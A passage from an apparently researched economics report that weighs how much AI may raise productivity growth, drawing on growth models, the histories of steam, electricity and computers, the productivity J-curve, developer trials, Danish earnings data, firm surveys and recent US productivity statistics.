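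This calculation fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. Weak links still limit output at every moment, but there are fewer of them each year. But if automation stalls before the last essential tasks, x falls to zero and only the baseline is left.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects the hardest tasks to cause almost no stall in growth, predicting that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and later limits will come from constraints such as energy. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect machines whose learning carries over from one task to another. The blogger thinks nearly all the disagreement about growth is due to disagreement about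 when human-level robots will arrive.

That is probably right about where the disagreement lies, but there is little evidence for 2030. The evidence is mainly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, including METR's measure of task length, and the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building. To do either, a machine would have to work safely in places not designed for it.

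Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues more broadly that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once. In reality, the tasks that hold back output become expensive, so inventors have a strong incentive to work on them. The same incentive existed throughout the period since 1950, so the past rate of automation already reflects it. But it may grow stronger as each remaining task takes a larger share of spending.

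Coey would also add "digital workers", AI systems that firms can build in growing numbers, as a separate kind of labour. The model already allows machines to replace people completely at a task, so adding digital workers would change the result only if firms could multiply them faster, or use them for more tasks, than other machines. Two further suggestions could matter more. One is to separate ideas about AI from other ideas, because the model cannot currently represent AI that improves itself. The other is to drop the assumption that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate as in the past, because AI may slow this by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work. Φ is already 0.95 in the slow simulation, so lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would push Φ above 1. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

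Driverless cars show how long the last part of a task can take to automate. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, a US defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Engineers spent most of that time on rare situations a car must handle before it can drive itself. x could rise far above its historical rate if AI can learn other jobs without two decades of work on each. But if every job needs its own long effort, even very capable AI would leave growth close to the slow simulation for decades.

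## What steam, electricity and computers did to productivity

Steam engines, electric power and computers each spread through much of the economy, and each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because many industries use them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Their history is the main evidence on how much a technology like AI might raise growth and how long that might take.

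In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared how much steam, electricity and computers contributed to growth. For each, he counted the contribution from firms' investment in more engines, motors or computers per worker, and the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) from producing the equipment, or the power it supplies, more cheaply. These two counts leave out some gains, which economists call spillovers and have to estimate separately. For example, a factory owner who rearranges the work to suit electric motors may gain more than the motors cost.

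### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830, steam still supplied British industry with no more power than waterwheels did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. The table shows how many percentage points a year steam added to British labour productivity growth, excluding spillovers, as estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

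| Period | Steam engines in industry | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth during the decades people usually associate with the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and two-thirds of that peak came from railways.

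Early steam power was expensive. One horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, mainly because engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold steam at high pressure. For the same work, Watt's engines burned 12.5 pounds of coal, while high-pressure engines burned 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) concludes that steam realised its potential only with these later engines.

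Crafts's calculation for 1870 to 1910 shows that even large savings had a small effect on growth. The yearly cost of a horsepower, adjusted for inflation, fell by £3.90. British firms used 9.66 million horsepower in steam engines by the end of the period, so they saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

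Spillovers could make these figures too low. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been larger afterwards, when steadier engines made bigger factories practical. As a generous upper limit for 1780 to 1860, the 2001 paper credits steam with all TFP growth in the cotton, wool and iron industries, which adds only 0.22 percentage points a year. Steam could not have added much more, because farms and most service businesses hardly used it. In 1870, almost half of all steam power was still in mines and cotton mills.

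### Electricity

Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but factories gained little from it for almost 40 years. In the three decades before 1919, TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year. It then grew by more than 5 per cent a year until 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

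In a steam-powered factory, heavy shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often kept the shafts and belts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The greater benefits came when they gave every machine its own motor, which became common in the 1920s. Without overhead shafts, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster, and they could alter one department without stopping the others.

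A new layout usually required a new building, and for years it was unprofitable to scrap old factories that still worked. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced small generators inside factories. An investment boom then gave firms the chance to build new plants. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

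The economic historian Paul David made this episode famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which used it to explain why productivity had grown so slowly in the early computer age. But the American labour market also changed in the 1920s. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that higher wages led employers to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer, which also raised productivity.

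Economists estimate electricity's spillovers by checking whether productivity accelerated more in industries that installed more motors. David attributed nearly half of the acceleration in manufacturing to these spillovers. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) uses better data and attributes about a third to them, or 1.26 percentage points a year. It finds that electricity accounted for only 28 per cent of all TFP growth in manufacturing in the 1920s. Both spillover estimates could be too high if industries that were already doing well bought more motors.

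Manufacturing was also only about a quarter of the economy. Crafts estimates that electricity added about 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth in the 1920s, excluding spillovers. Spillovers raise the total to about 1 point using Crafts's 2001 figure, which is based on earlier work by David and Wright, or to about 0.6 using the lower estimate by Bakker and colleagues.

### Computers

In 1987, Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel later estimated how much information technology (IT), including software and communications equipment, had contributed to US labour productivity growth. The table gives their 2002 estimates, as Crafts reports them, in per cent or percentage points a year.

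| Period | Use of IT equipment and software | TFP growth in making them | Total from IT | Labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

By these estimates, IT was already producing half of all labour productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Growth was disappointing because its other sources had weakened. Labour productivity had grown by 2.75 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, when computers were still rare. Crafts therefore thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much of computers so soon. Even before 1990, IT contributed more each year than steam did at its peak. Part of this difference arises because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which historians cannot do for steam engines. But the adjustment accounts for less than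 0.2 percentage points, and IT is still ahead without it.

Labour productivity growth finally picked up after 1995, and IT's contribution to it rose by about as much, from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points. Other estimates of IT's contribution are lower. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel put it at 1.5 points a year from 1995 to 2004, according to Bakker and colleagues. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found 1.07 points for 1995 to 1998, partly because they defined income more broadly, which gives IT a smaller share.

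Estimates of TFP growth outside the IT industry have changed substantially, so economists are less certain about spillovers from computers. Early estimates showed this growth more than doubling, to 1.13 points a year in the late 1990s, and many economists suspected that computers were responsible. Oliner and Sichel's 2002 estimates, which include the recession year 2001, lowered the figure to 0.47 points. The later estimate for 1995 to 2004 is 0.90 points.

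The boom lasted about nine years. By Gordon's figures, US TFP growth then fell by more than half. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth in output per hour at 1.5 per cent a year over the business cycle that ended in 2019, almost the same as in the early 1990s.

The next table compares the three technologies. The date for computers is that of the first commercial microprocessor.

| Technology and country | Starting point | Delay before the peak | Peak contribution to growth, points a year | Peak period |
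|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | about 80 years | 0.4 | 1850–1870 |
| Electricity, United States | first commercial power stations, early 1880s | about 40 years | 0.3, or 0.6 to 1.0 with spillovers | 1920s |
| Computers, United States | microprocessor, 1971 | about 25 years | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1995–2004 |

### Why the gains took so long

*AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a University of Sussex summary of Crafts's later research, gives three reasons why new technologies take time to raise productivity. Engineers improve the technology in many small steps, the equipment becomes affordable only gradually, and firms need time to reorganise their work.

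The main obstacles for steam were poor engines and expensive power. Mill owners had no reason to switch while waterwheels were cheaper. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and firms then had to reorganise and replace whole buildings to get the full benefit, which delayed it further. Computers became cheaper very quickly, and firms could install them without altering their buildings. Yet Crafts cites studies of individual firms which found that the largest gains came some years after the purchase, once managers had changed how people worked.

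A technology also has little effect on national output while it is a small part of the economy. Steam engines and railways together took until the third quarter of the nineteenth century to reach the share of the capital stock that IT had in the 1980s.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around a new computer system. The firm pays for the same number of hours but sells about 5 per cent less, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are valuable, but statisticians do not count them as output. When the procedures later raise sales, measured productivity rises by more than it should, because statisticians do not count them as capital either.

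Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in 2021 and named it the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the error over time. It starts near zero, dips while firms invest heavily in things that statisticians miss, and later rises above zero. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, give a formula for it, which can be rearranged as

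understatement of TFP growth = θ × (gI − gK − gA)

Here θ is unmeasured investment as a share of output, gI is its growth rate, gK is the growth rate of ordinary capital and gA is measured TFP growth. If unmeasured investment is 5 per cent of output and grows by 20 per cent a year, while capital grows by 3 per cent and TFP by 1 per cent, the statistics understate TFP growth by 0.05 × 16, or 0.8 points. If unmeasured investment later shrinks by 10 per cent a year, they overstate it by 0.7 points. The error therefore depends on how fast unmeasured investment is changing, and a constant amount of reorganisation, however large, causes only a small error.

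Nobody can observe this spending directly, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors inferred it from share prices. If investors value a company at an extra $3 for each extra $1 of software it owns, the other $2 presumably reflects assets such as trained staff and better procedures. Bounfour and colleagues report that, for software, the largest understatement of US TFP growth this method found after 2006 was 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding that to Gordon's 0.40 per cent for the decade after 2004 would make TFP growth about as fast as in the decade before. But 0.7 is the highest value, not the average, and the earlier decade would need a correction too.

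Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. Errors were larger in the United States, reaching 1.4 points for software and 1.6 points when they added research and changes in organisation. Errors for software were mostly below 0.4 points in Germany and Britain, and France and Japan had almost none. Only Britain showed a clear J-curve for investment in organisation, where productivity growth was understated by up to 0.8 points and then overstated after 2018.

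These estimates depend on share prices measuring the value of hidden investment correctly. But investors also pay more for companies that face little competition, and sometimes for companies they are too optimistic about, and the method would count both premiums as hidden assets. This could explain some of the gap between the United States, with its very valuable technology companies, and the other four countries. Several estimates for individual countries were implausibly low, and Bounfour and colleagues replaced them with averages for all five. The mechanism is sound, but its effect could easily be half or twice the size estimated in these studies.

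The J-curve also explains only part of the earlier delays. Statisticians may miss some of a technology's gains while firms prepare to use it, but factories that still ran on shafts and belts had no large unmeasured gains. Most of electricity's benefits arrived late because firms made the necessary changes late.

### A temporary boost, or a reason growth did not fall

One interpretation of this history is that each new technology raises the level of productivity over the decade or two that firms and households take to absorb it, but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate. A paper for the American Economic Association gives the light bulb as an example. The computer boom was similar. From 1995 to 2004, IT contributed about 0.8 percentage points a year more to productivity growth than before, which made output per hour about 7 per cent higher after nine years than it would otherwise have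 been. Growth then returned to roughly its earlier rate. If AI has a similar effect, US growth might rise from 2 to about 3 per cent for a decade.

These figures may even overstate the gains from new technology. Crafts points out that the method counts everything the new equipment contributed, without subtracting what firms would have earned by investing the same money in something else, such as the extra canals Britain would have built if it had no railways.

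The other interpretation is that growth would have slowed without these inventions, and forecasts that extrapolate the 2 per cent trend rely on it. IT supplied half of labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. In that period, growth from all other sources combined had fallen to about a quarter of the total growth rate of the 1950s and 1960s. If AI likewise replaced gains that were running out, it could be very important and still leave growth near 2 per cent.

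Growth after electrification fits neither account perfectly. TFP growth in the US private economy rose from 0.7 per cent a year in the 1910s to 1.7 per cent in the 1920s. It continued to rise and reached 2.2 per cent in 1960 to 1973, by the estimates of Bakker and colleagues, so the boost did not wear off after ten years. However, they found clear evidence of spillovers from electricity only in the 1920s and none in the 1930s, when large gains came from chain stores, railways and other businesses far from the technological frontier. They conclude that growth had many separate causes and no dominant technology.

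The Industrial Revolution as a whole is a better precedent for faster growth than any one of its machines. British output grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1760 and 1780 and by 2.4 per cent between 1831 and 1873. Some of the faster growth came from a faster-growing workforce, but Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the entire acceleration in output per worker to new technology. Since steam added little before 1830, most of the early gains must have come from other inventions.

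Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essential change was the "invention of a new method of invention", which made technology improve faster in the long run. AI could have a similar effect if it makes research more productive. The IMF (2025) describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new way of inventing things. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, notes that general-purpose technologies usually change economies gradually, but that AI might be more revolutionary.

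Britain's Industrial Revolution is the strongest historical argument that AI could do more than computers did, but the argument depends on AI's effect on research, not on how many firms use it. Slow growth in the early years would be weak evidence against a later acceleration. British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831, so an economist with good statistics in 1830 would have had little reason to predict modern growth. The precedent is much weaker support for explosive growth, because Britain's growth rate took most of a century to quadruple. The same increase today would raise US growth from 2 to 8 per cent a year, which is far above most forecasts but well below 30 per cent.

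### Whether AI will spread faster

Many people expect AI to have a shorter delay than earlier technologies. The delays in the table above have shrunk from 80 years to 40 and then 25. If the delay for AI were half that for computers, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI's contribution to productivity would peak in about 2035.

But the trend depends on which year is chosen as each technology's start. Companies bought their first commercial computers in the early 1950s, more than 40 years before the productivity boom, about as long as factories took to benefit from electricity. AI has no obvious starting date either, since firms were using machine learning well before ChatGPT. With only three earlier technologies to compare, the apparent trend is weak evidence.

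The argument about equipment is more convincing. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so a firm can start using AI within days. It rents the expensive computing hardware from a company that runs data centres, much as a factory owner in the 1920s bought electricity from a regional power station. In that respect AI has started at a stage that electric power took more than 30 years to reach. Suppliers still have to build the data centres, and any work that needs robots will require new equipment.

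Even after electricity became cheap, its productivity gains were delayed because firms still had to change how they worked. Bounfour and colleagues' results suggest that the same was true of computers. Firms in Europe and Japan could buy much the same software as American firms but, if share prices are a fair guide, they seem to have been held back by spending far less on the reorganisation that goes with it.

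Unlike earlier technologies, AI can do some of this reorganisation itself. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, prepare training material and help plan new procedures. This could greatly shorten the technical part of the work, but other parts would still take time. Managers have to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes, staff have to accept different jobs, and regulators and customers may want proof that the new arrangement is safe. New firms can avoid some of these difficulties by building their procedures around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with electric motors, but they need years to win customers from established firms.

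David (1989) warned against taking the comparison between computers and electric power too literally, and the warning also applies to AI. A 40-year delay looks unlikely for a technology that people can use the day it is released. A delay of some years is much harder to rule out, because the organisations using electricity and computers largely caused the earlier delays.

Faster adoption would also make the boost to growth larger but shorter. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy 15 per cent more productive. If firms take 20 years to adopt it, annual growth is 0.7 percentage points higher over that period. If they take five years, growth is 2.8 points higher for those five years, which is more than computers added at their peak.

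## What AI has done for workers and firms so far

Electricity and computers raised productivity mostly after firms had changed how they worked. Firms have had four years to adjust to chatbots, and researchers have measured the results in experiments, payroll records and surveys of executives. AI often saves people a good deal of time on particular tasks, but most executives say it has not yet made their firms more productive.

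### The first experiments

Acemoglu based his estimate of AI's cost savings on two early experiments, a randomised trial of ChatGPT in writing tasks by Noy and Zhang (2023) and a study of an AI assistant for customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). Less skilled workers gained the most in both. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that output rose by 34 per cent among novice support agents, more than twice the average gain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they had it, so part of the benefit was training. The same paper cites a study in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to find a correct solution.

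The 56 per cent saving for programmers, which Acemoglu also tried in his formula, comes from an experiment in which 95 developers each built a simple web server, some using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that this widely cited figure rests on a single two-hour exercise.

In randomised trials, Cui and colleagues tested an AI coding assistant on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. Junior staff gained most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

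### Experienced developers and newer tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. The tasks averaged two hours, and METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), METR attributed the slowdown partly to the time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

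In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new participants needed 4 per cent less. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken.

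Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's judgement, which was badly wrong in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR could check the public work of two people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

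There seems to be no published randomised trial of 2026 models in ordinary work. The best substitute is a study of engineers at Microsoft, which introduced two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used the records of engineers who never tried the agents to predict what early adopters would have produced without them. Over almost four months, adopters completed 24 per cent more pull requests than predicted. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which developers merge once it is ready. The engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain was in addition to any from those tools.

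The engineers who chose to use the agents might have become more productive anyway. To test for this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier, and found no gain. A bigger problem is measuring productivity by counting pull requests. An engineer who splits one change into two pull requests looks twice as productive, and hastily written code can cause extra work later.

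| Tools | Design | Developers | Effect of AI (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | randomised, one set exercise | 95 | 56% less time |
| AI coding assistant | randomised, ordinary work at three companies | 4,867 | 26% more tasks |
| Early 2025 tools | randomised, task by task | 16 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| Late 2025 tools | randomised, task by task | 10 returning | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
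| Late 2025 tools | randomised, task by task | 47 new | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Early 2026 agents | adopters compared with non-users | early adopters at Microsoft | 24% more pull requests (14.5% to 33.7% more) |

Newer tools probably help experienced developers more than the tools of early 2025 did. How much more is uncertain, because METR timed tasks that developers had chosen in advance, while the Microsoft study counted code changes of any size.

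### Danish earnings and hours

If AI makes people much more productive, their pay or hours might change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, teachers and accountants. They linked the answers to official monthly records and compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since the launch of ChatGPT.

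Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, but the gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Earnings and hours then changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

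Productivity could have risen despite these results. Employers may have kept the gains, or workers may have done the same job with less effort. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check because they had no company accounts after 2022. Their records also end in December 2024, before most firms had agents that could complete long tasks.

Chatbot users were more likely than others to move into a new occupation. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, though people who change jobs often get a pay rise with or without AI. Too few users moved to affect average earnings.

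### What firms report

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16 per cent of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and 53 per cent used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share was no longer rising.

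Other surveys have found much higher adoption. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The figure for the United States was 78 per cent, compared with the Census Bureau's 18 per cent for December 2025. They attribute such gaps to differences in timing, wording and who answers. Their survey counted uses ranging from writing text to robotics, so a firm that used AI very lightly could still be counted as a user.

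In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent a year. Executives expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 per cent. The US figure is about 0.75 percentage points a year, well within the range of the OECD's task-based estimates.

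The averages are rough. Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would barely affect the average. Executives also have to guess how much they would have sold without AI. They have predicted their own sales and employment well in the past, but those forecasts did not require separating the effect of one technology from everything else.

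*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect using company accounts from more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Productive firms tend to adopt AI first, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The study instead used adoption rates among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI. It estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent without reducing employment.

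The gains went mainly to medium and large firms, and Aldasoro and colleagues stress training staff and investing in software and data. They attribute the gains to more capital per worker, so total factor productivity rose by less than 4 per cent, if at all. Their estimate would also be too high if the industries in which American firms adopted AI were improving for other reasons. But an executive could easily miss a 4 per cent gain among ordinary changes in sales, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to. If firms producing half of a country's output each gained 4 per cent, national productivity would rise by 2 per cent once, not every year.

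### From a task to a firm

Suppose a firm's 100 employees work 4,000 hours a week, and AI saves 30 per cent of the time on a tenth of that work. AI then helps with 400 hours and saves 120, or 3 per cent of all hours. If employees spend 40 of the saved hours checking what the AI produced, 80 remain, or 2 per cent. If they use half of those for work that customers will pay for, output rises by about 1 per cent. If the firm takes three years to reach that point, AI adds about a third of a percentage point to its annual productivity growth over those years. Economists use the same kind of multiplication in their ten-year forecasts for whole countries.

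The largest reduction in this example, from 30 to 3 per cent, comes from the small share of hours affected. In Yotzov and colleagues' companion survey, US employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, less than 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. Even in software projects, code-related tasks take up only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, according to *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026). If a developer saves 56 per cent of the time on code, and code takes up 35 per cent of the job, the total saving is 20 per cent. That is enough to complete 24 per cent more work, close to the 26 per cent in Cui and colleagues' trials. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a large gain in an exercise can become a moderate one in a job.

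AI also creates work. Among the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35 per cent involved checking quality, ethics or compliance. Teachers, for example, have to detect homework written by AI, and 10 per cent of those who had never used a chatbot still had extra work because of AI. Another 26 per cent of the new tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace. This integration work is the kind of unmeasured investment behind the productivity J-curve, so some of it may raise productivity later.

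Productivity also depends on how people use the time AI saves them. In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users spent at least some of that time on other work, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks. But more work does not always produce more value. METR (2026) notes that people use AI to build convenient tools they would otherwise have done without. A researcher might make an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly benefit the project. People also do not necessarily move on to more important work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which office workers saved time without detectably changing their mix of tasks.

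Speeding up one stage of work can also create a backlog at the next. If a software team writes twice as many changes but its reviewers can approve only as many as before, customers receive nothing extra. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analysed developers' blog posts and online discussions, concludes that whether coding agents help or harm a project depends largely on code review, including the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises their work.

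Anthropic is an extreme example of AI speeding up one task much more than the work as a whole. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on research by assuming that coding once took half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the rest. In the simplest version, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Research also needs computing power, so a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

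Other METR staff disagree with parts of this analysis, and the eightfold figure may be inflated. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines of code for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for that would reduce the gain per researcher to about twofold.

Kwa also uses the eightfold increase in merged code to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the whole economy, AI would have had to make coding about 114 times as fast to produce that increase, and researchers would now spend 3.5 per cent of their time on coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. This suggests that weak links may hold back a research laboratory less than Jones and Tonetti's figure implies. It is limited evidence about the whole economy, because a researcher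 can switch between coding and planning experiments far more easily than a country can replace nursing with software.

### Paid freelance projects

Most of the evidence on firms and workers concerns older, weaker AI. The Remote Labor Index shows how fast the technology has improved. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, the figure was 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 per cent.

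The index measures something closer to a firm's output than most experiments do, because a finished project includes every step the client paid for. The improvement in scores is also a good reason not to extrapolate from the Danish records, which end in 2024, or from executives surveyed within a few months of the first score of 2.5 per cent. Their firms could not yet have benefited from AI's later abilities.

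But a score of 41.3 per cent does not mean a productivity gain of 41.3 per cent. The agent still fails on most projects, and somebody has to find out which. Suppose that a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking the result costs $60. A client who tries AI first, and hires the professional only if it fails, pays on average

$70 + 0.587 × $600 = $422

This is a saving of 30 per cent. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the average cost would have been $655, more than hiring the professional straight away. On these assumptions, AI is worth trying only once it succeeds on about 12 per cent of projects. Firms could therefore see no benefit for years and then a large one soon after AI passes that threshold. But if checking the AI's work cost $300, the client would do better to hire the professional even at the 2026 success rate.

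The index also covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely and deliver as a finished product. Most jobs depend on colleagues, customers or physical work, and many involve decisions that an employer wants a person to be responsible for. Agents that can complete whole projects will raise a firm's productivity mainly by increasing the share of its work that AI can do. If AI helped with half of all hours in the 100-person firm, instead of a tenth, and everything else stayed the same, the gain in output would rise from about 1 to about 5 per cent.

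## Whether AI explains the recent rise in US productivity growth

US output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, although most executives have yet to see a gain from AI in their own firms. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth comes from AI, because hiring, immigration and working habits changed in the same years.

### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS)'s preliminary estimate is that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, 2026). Output grew by 3.7 per cent and hours by 0.1 per cent. Output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

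Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.1 per cent from 1953 to 2019. Klein (2026) finds in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that growth in the year to mid-2026 was only slightly above the 2004 to 2019 trend.

Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 per cent in the third quarter, and the annual rate assumes that pace lasts a year. If statisticians had overestimated the quarter's output by 0.25 per cent, the annual rate would be one percentage point too high. The table combines figures from The Tribune, The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), Fleming's *Q1 2026* (2026), and two editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

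| Quarter | Annual rate in the quarter | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8% at first | 2.8% at first, later 2.5% |
| First, 2026 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4% at first, later 2.1% | 2.2% at first |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6%, preliminary | 2.1%, preliminary |

US productivity grew 2.5 per cent over the four quarters of 2025, according to the revised data. It grew about 2.2 per cent in 2024, judging by one-year and two-year growth rates from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, reported in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026).

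### The case for AI

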